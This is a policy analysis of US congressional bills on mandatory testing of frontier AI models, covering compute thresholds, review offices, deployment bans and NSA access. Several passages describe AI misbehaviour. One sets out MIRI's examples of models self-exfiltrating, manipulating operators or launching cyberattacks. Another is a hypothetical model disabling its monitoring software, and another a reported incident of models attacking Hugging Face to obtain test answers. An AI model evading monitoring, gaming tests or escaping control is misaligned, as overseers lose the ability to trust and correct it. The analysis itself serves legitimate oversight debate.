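Some supporters of mandatory testing see codifying CAISI as groundwork for it. An agency needs staff, computers and trusted tests to run a compulsory system, and if Congress required testing before these were in place, models would wait months for testing or pass after a cursory look. Obernolte has pursued both aims at once. Two weeks before he introduced H.R. 9363, he and Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, which would codify CAISI, authorise $300 million for it over three years and have it certify the private auditors that large developers would have to hire, according to Cybersecurity Dive. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary study whether CAISI should have "any additional authority".

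The opposing view is that writing the centre into law lets Congress appear to have dealt with testing. The bills pass committees easily because they require nothing of companies, and a unanimous vote for voluntary testing is weak evidence of support for mandatory testing. Members who voted for H.R. 9363 could later oppose a mandate on the grounds that the government already has a testing centre.

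The ban on using volunteered information for regulation is better evidence for this view, because it could directly obstruct enforcement. If a developer volunteered a model and the centre learned from the developer's own data that the model could break into power companies without human help, H.R. 9363 would bar any government from using that information to restrict the developer's related activities. If the bill had been law in June 2026 and the Commerce Department had relied on material that Anthropic gave CAISI voluntarily, Anthropic could have argued that the export controls on its models were illegal. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a separate law that lets an agency demand the same information.

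The risk of substitution grows if Congress gives something up in exchange. The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked many state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* insists that states keep full authority to legislate until a "truly strong federal framework" is in force. H.R. 9363 contains no general preemption of state law, so a supporter of mandatory testing gives up much less by voting for it.

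The first-step view fits the sponsors' behaviour better, because Obernolte and Cantwell both proposed binding measures in 2026 without waiting for a codification bill to pass. This also suggests that codification need not come first, since Congress can create a testing agency and a duty to use it in the same law. If Congress passes H.R. 9363 on its own, a later mandate should start by repealing the bar on regulatory use, or at least by adding an exception for serious dangers.

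## The 2024 Preserving American Dominance in AI Act: a review office in the Commerce Department

On 19 December 2024, one day after the Senate Commerce Committee formally reported the Future of AI Innovation Act, five senators introduced a bill that went beyond voluntary testing. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have required developers to test their most capable models before release and allowed a new office in the Commerce Department to prohibit the release. The sponsors were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and independent Angus King of Maine.

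### The framework of April 2024

All of the bill's sponsors except Hassan had outlined the idea eight months earlier in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Chuck Schumer and three other senators who were working on AI legislation. Romney had told a Senate hearing in September 2023 that AI frightened him more than it encouraged him, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

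The senators warned in their letter that terrorists or hostile states could use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They accepted that a determined person, especially one with the right training, could already find much of the information online, but they worried about a tool that would assemble it for someone with no training.

Under their framework, a developer would notify a federal overseer before starting to train a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft. The model would need an evaluation and a licence before release. Licences would be tiered, so a developer could publish the weights of a low-risk model but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators did not settle on an overseer, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body modelled on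 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for threats to national security.

By December the senators had dropped the licence and the notice before training. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, Moran said that they had taken feedback from the tech industry, government and others, but did not say who had asked for which change. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that IBM had argued in June that the government should avoid licensing and instead hold developers and users liable in court for harm. The bill also added radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, to the list of dangers.

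### Which models the bill covered

A model had to meet three conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations
- it was general-purpose, or its developer designed it to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
- users in the United States could access it

The compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models above it to report to the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the sponsors expected the threshold to cover only models "still yet to be developed" (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024).

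The condition about American users would have extended the bill to foreign developers that offered their models to Americans. But it fits badly in a bill about testing before release, because an unreleased model may have no users outside the company. The sponsors clearly meant to include such models, since they defined a developer as anyone who takes steps to start training a covered model. The definition also included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose. A small firm that adapted a published model and sold the result could therefore have had the same duties as the company that built the original.

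The commerce secretary could not change the threshold, only recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. In May 2024 comments on the framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, or three halvings, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to adjust the threshold without Congress.

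### The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office

The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to set up the office. Its head, an under secretary of commerce for AI safety, would have needed national security experience and Senate confirmation. Eight agencies, including the NSA, the Energy Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The sponsors chose to house the office in Commerce rather than another agency, but the loaned staff would have brought knowledge of weapons.

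The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, with pay set by the under secretary. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described this as "a team of 50 technical experts", but 50 was the maximum number of these special hires, and the office might have hired fewer. That limit was still well above the 15 in Obernolte's 2026 bill to codify CAISI. The 2024 bill authorised $50 million for the office but did not specify how many years the money had to cover.

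Senate confirmation would have given the under secretary some standing against the White House and the companies, and let senators question the nominee in public. The 2026 FRONTIER Act also relies on an under secretary, but the commerce secretary alone would make the appointment and the bill authorises no money for the post, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

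The AI Safety Institute would have stayed separate from the review office. It could have advised the office and the developers on reducing risks, but the bill gave it no role in reviewing models.

### From the test to a decision

Within a year of enactment, the under secretary would have had to design the evaluation, write the rules for reviews, and issue standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing risk during development. The office might not have opened until 180 days after enactment, leaving its staff about six months for this work.

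Developers would have had to follow those standards while training a covered model, along with cybersecurity standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for protecting model weights. They would have reported to the office on both.

The evaluation had to measure how far a model raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk above a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered model. To estimate the difference, testers might ask two groups of volunteers with similar training to plan the steps for growing a harmless virus. Both groups would have the internet, but only one would also have the model. If the group with the model did much better, the model would have raised the risk.

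The baseline excluded every covered model, including those already on sale, so a developer could not have defended a dangerous model by showing that a competitor's gave the same help. But this exclusion could also have led the office to refuse a model that gave criminals no new help.

The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test". The office would write it, and the developer would run it and send in the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary could then open a review but would not have to. In a review, officials would grade the results against a standard rubric, decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks, and check that it had followed the other rules. They could demand any additional materials they considered necessary, which might have included the model itself, although the text does not mention it.

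Under the Thune–Klobuchar bill, a company would have run the test and judged the result itself. S. 5616 would have had the government judge the result, but a developer could still have submitted a model it had not tested thoroughly. MIRI had asked for mandatory external audits of safety and security so that companies would not be "grading their own homework", but S. 5616 did not require them.

The bill required a review to finish within 90 days of the under secretary accepting the developer's notice. It set no deadline for accepting the notice, so a slow office could have delayed the start of the 90 days. The developer would have learned the result within five days of the review's end.

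The under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding that a model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security. The bill set no minimum number of casualties or level of probability, which left much to the under secretary's judgement. The under secretary had to explain a refusal. The developer could then submit new material for another review, which the office had to complete within 90 days, or appeal to the commerce secretary, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that failed two reviews and then lost an appeal could have spent more than nine months doing so. It might also have challenged the refusal in court on constitutional grounds.

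The senators had dropped the tiers along with the licence. The framework would have let the overseer license a model for restricted use if it seemed safe on the developer's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse, but dangerous if anyone could download it. MIRI had warned about this case in particular, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the safeguards away. Under the bill, the under secretary could only prohibit deployment or do nothing, and would probably have had to refuse such a model and suggest a narrower release in the feedback.

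### Release by default

The sponsors' press release promised "a presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but it works that way. A developer that had run the test and submitted the results could release its model unless the under secretary prohibited it, whereas the framework had proposed a licence.

The bill is less clear about whether a developer could release a model during a review. Section 9 banned the deployment only of models that the under secretary had already prohibited, and no other section required developers to wait for a decision. The commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation, possibly including a waiting period. Without one, a company could have published a model's weights the day after sending its notice, and a later prohibition would have come too late to prevent the release.

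The bill set a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model, and a fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking any other rule. It also let the attorney general ask a federal court to enforce it.

Read literally, the bill would not have made it a crime for a company to skip the test and tell nobody. The prison term depended on a prohibition, which could only follow a review, and the office could only begin a review after the developer gave notice. A company that gave no notice would still have faced fines of up to $90 million over 90 days, and a judge could have ordered it to comply. But if it expected to fail the test, it would have faced a lighter penalty for staying silent than for giving notice and then violating a prohibition. Congress could have closed this gap by making it a crime to knowingly deploy a covered model without notice.

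### Data centres, chip sellers and cloud providers

The bill also added duties for businesses that supply computing power, because reviewing finished models would do little good if the office did not know who could train one.

Owners of very large data centres would have had to report their names and each site's location. The rule would have applied to sites with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations, enough to train a covered model, would take about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, the same run would take about 29 days.

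A data centre half that size could do the job in two months, and its owner would not have had to report it. The developer would still have been covered, because the model's threshold counted total operations wherever they took place. The bill also did not specify the numerical precision of the operations. Many AI chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same data centre could fall above or below the reporting threshold depending on which its owner counted. Owners would have had to give only a name and an address, so the office would not have learned from their reports what anyone was training.

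The bill would have required cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to follow "know-your-customer" standards, similar to banks' identity checks. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, any internet address, the place of use and the identity of the real owners, and to report suspicious customers or transactions. The sponsors wanted to stop foreign adversaries from exploiting American hardware, but the checks applied only to foreign persons, and the bill counted every company organised under American law as a US person. A foreign company could therefore have avoided the checks by buying through an American subsidiary.

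### The argument over a narrow list of risks

The under secretary could not require developers to test for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. MIRI called the April framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing models, when a misaligned model might also cause a catastrophe even if its user meant well. MIRI's examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to gain resources, copies itself out of the developer's control, or manipulates its operators. Since such a model could do harm before release, MIRI wanted tests for autonomy during development as well as before deployment.

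The bill came seven months later and did not adopt this. Its cyber tests would have caught part of the danger, because a model that can break into computers has that ability whether or not a person directs it. They would not have shown whether the model was likely to do so unprompted. The bill also tied evaluation to deployment, so it would not have covered internal use.

In their April letter, the senators said that their framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. They also wanted to avoid shutting out new companies or causing the United States to lose its lead. A short list of risks also has practical advantages. The government already employs people who can recognise a dangerous answer about nerve agents, whereas MIRI conceded that testing for autonomy was much harder and needed significant new research.

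That is a good reason to start with a short list, but a poor reason to forbid the office from extending it. The under secretary would have had to complete a first study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" within three years, but could only report the findings to Congress. If researchers had developed a reliable test for loss of control, the office could not have required it without a new law.

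Some senators still preferred a narrow list of risks almost two years later. In September 2026, Cruz described the bill he was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar as aimed at "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

### Why the bill went no further

In June 2024, Romney told Roll Call that the proposal was unlikely to become law that year "because we move as slow as molasses". The sponsors introduced S. 5616 fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a page from the science-policy tracker FYI, records no action after the bill's introduction. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate on 3 January 2025, the day the bill expired.

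Nobody seems to have expected the bill to pass in two weeks. Romney offered it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration, and the Center for AI Policy called it a blueprint for 2025. But on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the sponsors had taken their compute threshold from (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026), and the new administration turned to deregulation.

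The other four sponsors remained in the Senate, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill by early December 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had been calling for a licensing regime since 2023, introduced another Senate proposal for compulsory testing in September 2025.

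## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025: compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal first proposed licensing in a framework for AI legislation they published in September 2023. At the time, Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a Senate subcommittee on technology law, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. The text from Blumenthal's office would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have had to test models before deployment, manage the risks and report harmful incidents. The body could have audited them, and individuals could have sued over harm. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of that year, according to Inside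 Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified weapons work. Congress would decide later what to do about the results. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, dropping the licence, independent body and right to sue that they had proposed two years earlier. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, Hawley promised "common-sense testing and oversight" that would keep Congress and the public better informed. Blumenthal accused the companies of rushing unsafe products to market without basic testing.

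### The compute threshold

The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary may write a rule changing this definition, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president. Most federal rules, by contrast, take effect unless Congress acts to stop them.

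As algorithms improve, this threshold would go out of date, just as the Romney bill's would have. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that the replacement clause is meant to deal with this. If so, it is a weak remedy. If a developer matched a covered model's abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department would have to draft a rule and then, since the bill provides no fast track, probably find 60 votes in the Senate before it could ask for the model. In effect, the secretary could only suggest an amendment, which is all the 2024 Romney bill would have let the commerce secretary do. This limit does at least stop the department from extending its own reach to small companies and universities.

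### What counts as an "adverse AI incident"

The department's tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes:

- a loss of control
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government turns the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
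- scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for instance by hiding what it can do
- an attempt at any of the above

Unlike the Romney bill, S. 2938 puts loss of control first and never mentions biological or chemical weapons, which it could cover only under weaponisation. This answers MIRI's objection to the Romney bill's narrower list, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for targeting the failures most likely to end in catastrophe.

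The definitions are very loose. A loss of control includes any case where a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", and only one of the seven kinds of loss of control requires any harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 120 words after its operator set a limit of 100. Unless the testers decided for themselves which deviations were dangerous and which were only a nuisance, every model would constantly cause incidents.

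The labour-market item has a different problem, which is that no test of a single model can predict job losses. Testers can measure how many of a bookkeeper's tasks a model performs well, but whether bookkeepers then lose their jobs depends on prices, employers and every other model on the market. The drafting is also odd, because the "and" means a model would have to damage civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once.

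The best reply to these complaints is that the definition sets out what the department should look for, and a developer whose model does one of these things has not broken the law. Hawley told Raw Story in 2026 that the bill was "pretty modest" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*), and on this point he was right. The definition's breadth matters more for what the department can demand. The secretary may ask for anything "necessary to carry out the program", and a programme that studies civil liberties and job losses can justify many requests.

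S. 2938 defines an adverse incident but, unlike the 2023 framework, does not require anyone to report one. A company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's network, for example, would have to tell the Energy Department only if the department asked. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, has warned that testing before deployment "is not enough" and wants lawmakers to add incident reporting so that the government can learn from what goes wrong later.

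### What developers must hand over

On request, a developer would have to supply the model's code, training data and weights, the software people use to access it, and detailed information about its architecture and training. With the weights, officials could run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards themselves, instead of trusting the company to send them a faithful copy.

The bill calls for red-teaming at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that testers expect in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange blind evaluations, as well as assessments by outside experts.

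A developer has to send the items in this list only on request, and the bill does not require it to tell the department that a new model exists.

### What the deployment ban requires

Section 4 of the bill bans anyone from deploying a covered model unless they participate in the programme and provide the materials the secretary requests.

The bill contains no safety criteria and gives no official the power to approve or reject a model. It is also unclear whether a test has to take place, because the programme must "offer" testing and the bill never explains what a developer has to do to participate. Some early coverage made the bill sound much stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target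 AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment".

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it on 1 September. In June the department asks for the weights, the code and an account of the training. The developer sends everything within a week and lends the testers two engineers. In 12 of 50 trials the model switches off the software that monitors it, and a copy without safeguards plans a workable attack on a city's water supply. In August the developer receives a formal report with these findings and a list of recommended containment measures.

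The company may still release the model on 1 September and ignore all the recommendations, because it has participated and supplied the materials, so the ban no longer applies. Officials who wanted to stop the release would need to use another law, as the Commerce Department did when it turned to export controls in June 2026. The public might never learn the findings, since the bill provides for classified testing and does not require the department to publish the report. If the model did cause damage and a court were allowed to see the report, it could hurt the company by proving that the company knew of the risk.

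Under the bill, a developer that refuses to hand over its training data because it considers the data a trade secret cannot release its model, even if the model is harmless. It also owes at least $1 million for every day it refuses.

The ban depends on whether a developer cooperates, not on how dangerous its model is. S. 2938 therefore mainly requires developers to give the department access, although the department could make assessment compulsory by reading "participate" broadly.

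### How long testing could hold up a release

The bill sets no deadline for the testers, so the first developer was lucky that they finished in August. If they had wanted to continue until December, the developer would have argued that it had met both duties in June. The department could have answered that leaving a test halfway through is not participation, or it could have kept sending new requests.

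Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The bill gives nobody a veto, but his warning has some merit, because a slow or hostile department could hold back a model for months without finding anything wrong with it, and the developer would have no adverse decision to appeal. The Romney bill gave its reviewers 90 days. A similar limit here, with a rule that developers wait until it runs out, would protect companies from endless testing and stop them from releasing a model before the testing had properly begun.

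Another timing problem is that the bill has no effective date. Its duties would apply from the day it became law, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers could not participate until then. Taken literally, the bill would make every new release illegal for up to three months, and arguably also selling access to covered models already on the market. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

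### Models kept for internal use

The bill defines deploying a model as giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use a new model among its own staff for as long as it liked without triggering the ban. MIRI regards this as a missed opportunity and wants developers to disclose models before training begins and before internal use.

The bill covers somewhat more than this criticism implies. The duties to participate and to supply materials apply to every covered developer, even one that deploys nothing, and covered developers include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Breaching either duty is enough to incur the fine. The secretary could therefore ask for the weights of a model that only a company's employees use, and fine the company for refusing.

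A company could make two arguments that the bill does not cover its model. The bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through training may not have reached that threshold yet. The bill also covers only systems meant for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and a company might claim that a research model was never meant for sale. The second argument looks weak if the model is writing code for the company's commercial products.

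MIRI is still right about the practical effect, because the secretary cannot request a model that the department does not know about. The department might solve this by regularly asking each developer for a list of its training runs, but requiring developers to notify the department would be much safer.

Events in 2026 made the gap look more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test of their hacking abilities, as Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported. The attack arose from OpenAI's own testing, so a ban on deployment would not have prevented it. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

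### Reports, licences and "potential nationalization"

Besides reporting to each developer, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If it took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. The plan would have to summarise the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", although the senators dropped a licence from their own bill. It would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether Congress should create a new agency or provide more money. The department would update the plan at least once a year.

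The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. AI would not have to exceed human ability to meet this definition, although the word "superintelligence" suggests it would. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

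Reason found that clause ominous, while MIRI took it as a sign that the senators were serious about the danger. The clause would have the department write a proposal but would not let it seize a company. Congress would need to pass another law to carry out the proposal. MIRI objects that the plan would cover only the United States. It wants the department to explain how the country could make sure that nobody builds superintelligence abroad either.

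The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not repeal the deployment ban on the same date, but the duty to participate would presumably have no effect once the programme ended.

### Large fines and no new money

A developer that broke either duty or the deployment ban would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. In the Romney bill, $1 million a day was the maximum for most violations. Biometric Update thinks the new minimum is enough to stop even the largest companies from treating the fine as a business cost. That is doubtful for a company with a very profitable model, unless a court went well above the minimum. A small firm that adapted a published model would be in a worse position, because this bill counts it as a developer, as Romney's does, and applies the same minimum to it.

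The bill provides no money for the programme, so the department would have to pay for testers and computing time out of its existing budget. The bill also gives it no special authority to hire experts at higher salaries. The department could request funding in its plan for Congress, but by then it would have been testing models for most of a year. The lack of money makes the lack of a deadline a bigger worry, because an understaffed team would take longer to test each model.

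### Would the weights be safe?

The most detailed criticism concerns a near copy of the bill, Title VI of a long discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. Title VI adopts the Energy Department programme and its deployment ban, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The draft's provisions would normally take effect 180 days after enactment, which would probably close the gap at the start of S. 2938.

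The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects mainly to giving the Energy Department model weights, because every extra copy is another target for spies. The weights hold billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

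This is a strong objection to the bill as written. Supporters can reply that a business network is not a classified one and that the programme is supposed to offer classified testing. But the bill does not require the department to keep weights on classified systems or to delete them after a test. Congress could add both rules, or have officials test models on the developer's premises, where no new copy is needed.

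Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security and follows such bills closely, observes in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) that nothing would stop the department from sharing what it collects, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of voluntary sharing is real, but the risk from information requests is smaller than it sounds, because the Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and classified documents. Coyle also expects the programme to grow into full regulation. The sponsors might agree, since the bill's stated purpose is to prepare for it, but the department would still need a new law from Congress before it could license anyone.

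The foundation also asks why the Energy Department should build a programme in 90 days, with no money, when CAISI already knows the developers. In September 2026 Hawley defended the bill by saying that the administration was testing models informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That answers people who think testing is unnecessary, but not the foundation, because much of the informal testing happens at CAISI, which is in another department.

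The foundation argued in April 2026 that CAISI's creation had settled the question of compulsory testing in favour of voluntary agreements, which it called "a healthy equilibrium". The export controls of June 2026 upset that equilibrium.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested her support might be enough to get the bill considered, unless opposition from the AI industry stopped it. By June the committee had taken no action, and Blackburn was the only one of its 28 members to have cosponsored the bill, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

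The sponsors tried again after the summer's hacking incidents, writing to congressional leaders in mid-September to ask for a vote, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued that swarms of rogue agents had left no doubt about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

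The leaders were not persuaded. Thune, by then the majority leader, was working on a separate bill with Klobuchar. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call that no AI proposal was close to a vote. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past the elections.

On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, but Hawley spent the hearing promoting a new bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. The other Republicans mostly talked about staying ahead of China. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use,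 the stages that S. 2938 handles worst.

The Senate left for the midterms without voting on S. 2938, which will expire with this Congress unless it gets a vote. Hawley's liability proposal would complement the bill, since a damning report from the Energy Department would be good evidence that a company had been reckless.

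## Two 2026 bills that give models to the National Security Agency before release

Two bills introduced in 2026 would require developers to give their models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, so its staff know a great deal about breaking into computers. Executive Order 14409 lets the agency's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models" but does not require developers to cooperate.

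Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 (S. 5061) on 21 July. It would give the NSA at least 21 days with each frontier model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the second bill, the American AI Security Act, in September.

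Sen. Mark Warner presented S. 5061 as part of a package of AI bills. The package also includes a SAFE AI Act, which deals with sexual images and is unrelated to the House draft of the same name. Warner told the Senate that the country's worst security failures tend to happen when it sees a danger coming and does nothing until the damage is done, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public the same day as his speech. The attack pushed more lawmakers towards mandatory testing, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

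### A definition based on abilities

S. 5061 defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance at tasks" that seriously endanger national security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety. The bill sets no compute threshold, and a system that combines several models can also qualify.

The wording closely follows President Biden's Executive Order 14110, with two limits removed. Biden's definition applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers learned in training), and only if someone could "easily" modify them to reach the dangerous level.

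Unlike a compute threshold, a definition based on a model's abilities does not go out of date as algorithms improve. But it is harder to apply, because a developer has to test a model to learn its abilities, while it can calculate training compute in advance. The phrase "could be modified" adds to the difficulty, because almost any model could become good at something dangerous with enough further training. A small firm about to publish a modest programming model could not tell from the text whether it had to contact the NSA first.

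### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out which abilities count. The commerce secretary would set up the board at NIST within 90 days. NIST, the secretary, the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The secretary would also add outside experts, some from AI companies and some independent of them. All members would need a Top Secret clearance.

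The board would design technical evaluations to find out which capabilities, alone or in combination, reach the dangerous level. It might conclude, for example, that a model reaches that level if it can both find flaws in common software and write working exploits, but not if it can only find flaws. It would also recommend how companies should document their models, guard against disloyal employees and fund safety research.

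The board must hold its first meeting within 120 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the evaluations. Developers' duty to give access has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, months before the board met. The definitions could take years. Commenting on a different framework, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of what companies must report four years later.

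Even after the board finished, its findings might not bind anyone, because the bill's definition of a frontier model does not refer to them. No official would designate a model in advance, as the NSA's director does under the executive order. The company would have to judge whether its model met the definition, and NIST's director could later decide that it had judged wrongly.

Another problem is that a strict reading of the conflict-of-interest rules would keep the company experts out of the board's most important votes. Members may not vote on matters from which their employers would "directly and materially benefit", and every developer has a stake in where the line falls.

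### What the NSA would receive

S. 5061 would require providers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. This access would include the weights and the configuration files and software needed to run the model. Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 5061 does not require access to training data. Congress wrote the centre into law in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, whereas CAISI does not yet have a statute.

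The duty applies automatically, so the NSA would not need to discover that a model existed and then request it. This fixes one of the main weaknesses of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. However, the deadline depends on the release date, so a company could use a model internally for as long as it liked without telling anyone. The bill also leaves open whether each updated version needs its own 21 days, which matters for companies that update their models every few weeks.

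*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes this as "a mandatory secure testing environment", but only the access is mandatory. Section 3, which contains the testing provisions, does not list any tests or require the NSA to finish one before release. It also places no limits on what the agency does with the weights afterwards, so the NSA could keep them or use the model to look for software flaws that its own hackers could exploit. Congress could address this by adding a rule on use and deletion, though that would leave open the larger question of whether an intelligence agency should do the testing at all.

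The NSA would also run a testbed where people outside the agency could try models before their public release. A water utility could have an unreleased model attack a copy of its control system, see how the model got in, and fix the vulnerabilities before criminals had access to the same model. Companies that write software for such utilities could do the same. Independent researchers would get subsidised access, but the NSA could restrict what they published to protect classified or proprietary information.

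Section 3 provides no money for the subsidy. It directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked 18 months before Warner introduced the bill. The reference is probably left over from an older draft.

Providers would also have to register each frontier model with NIST before release. They could contest the need to register, and could attest that they had submitted the model to the testbed. The bill describes a registry of models "available to the public" but does not specify whether the public could read the registry. The bill attaches a fine only to the duty to give the NSA access, although *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a page on the bill-tracking site PRIA, states that companies could be fined for failing to register.

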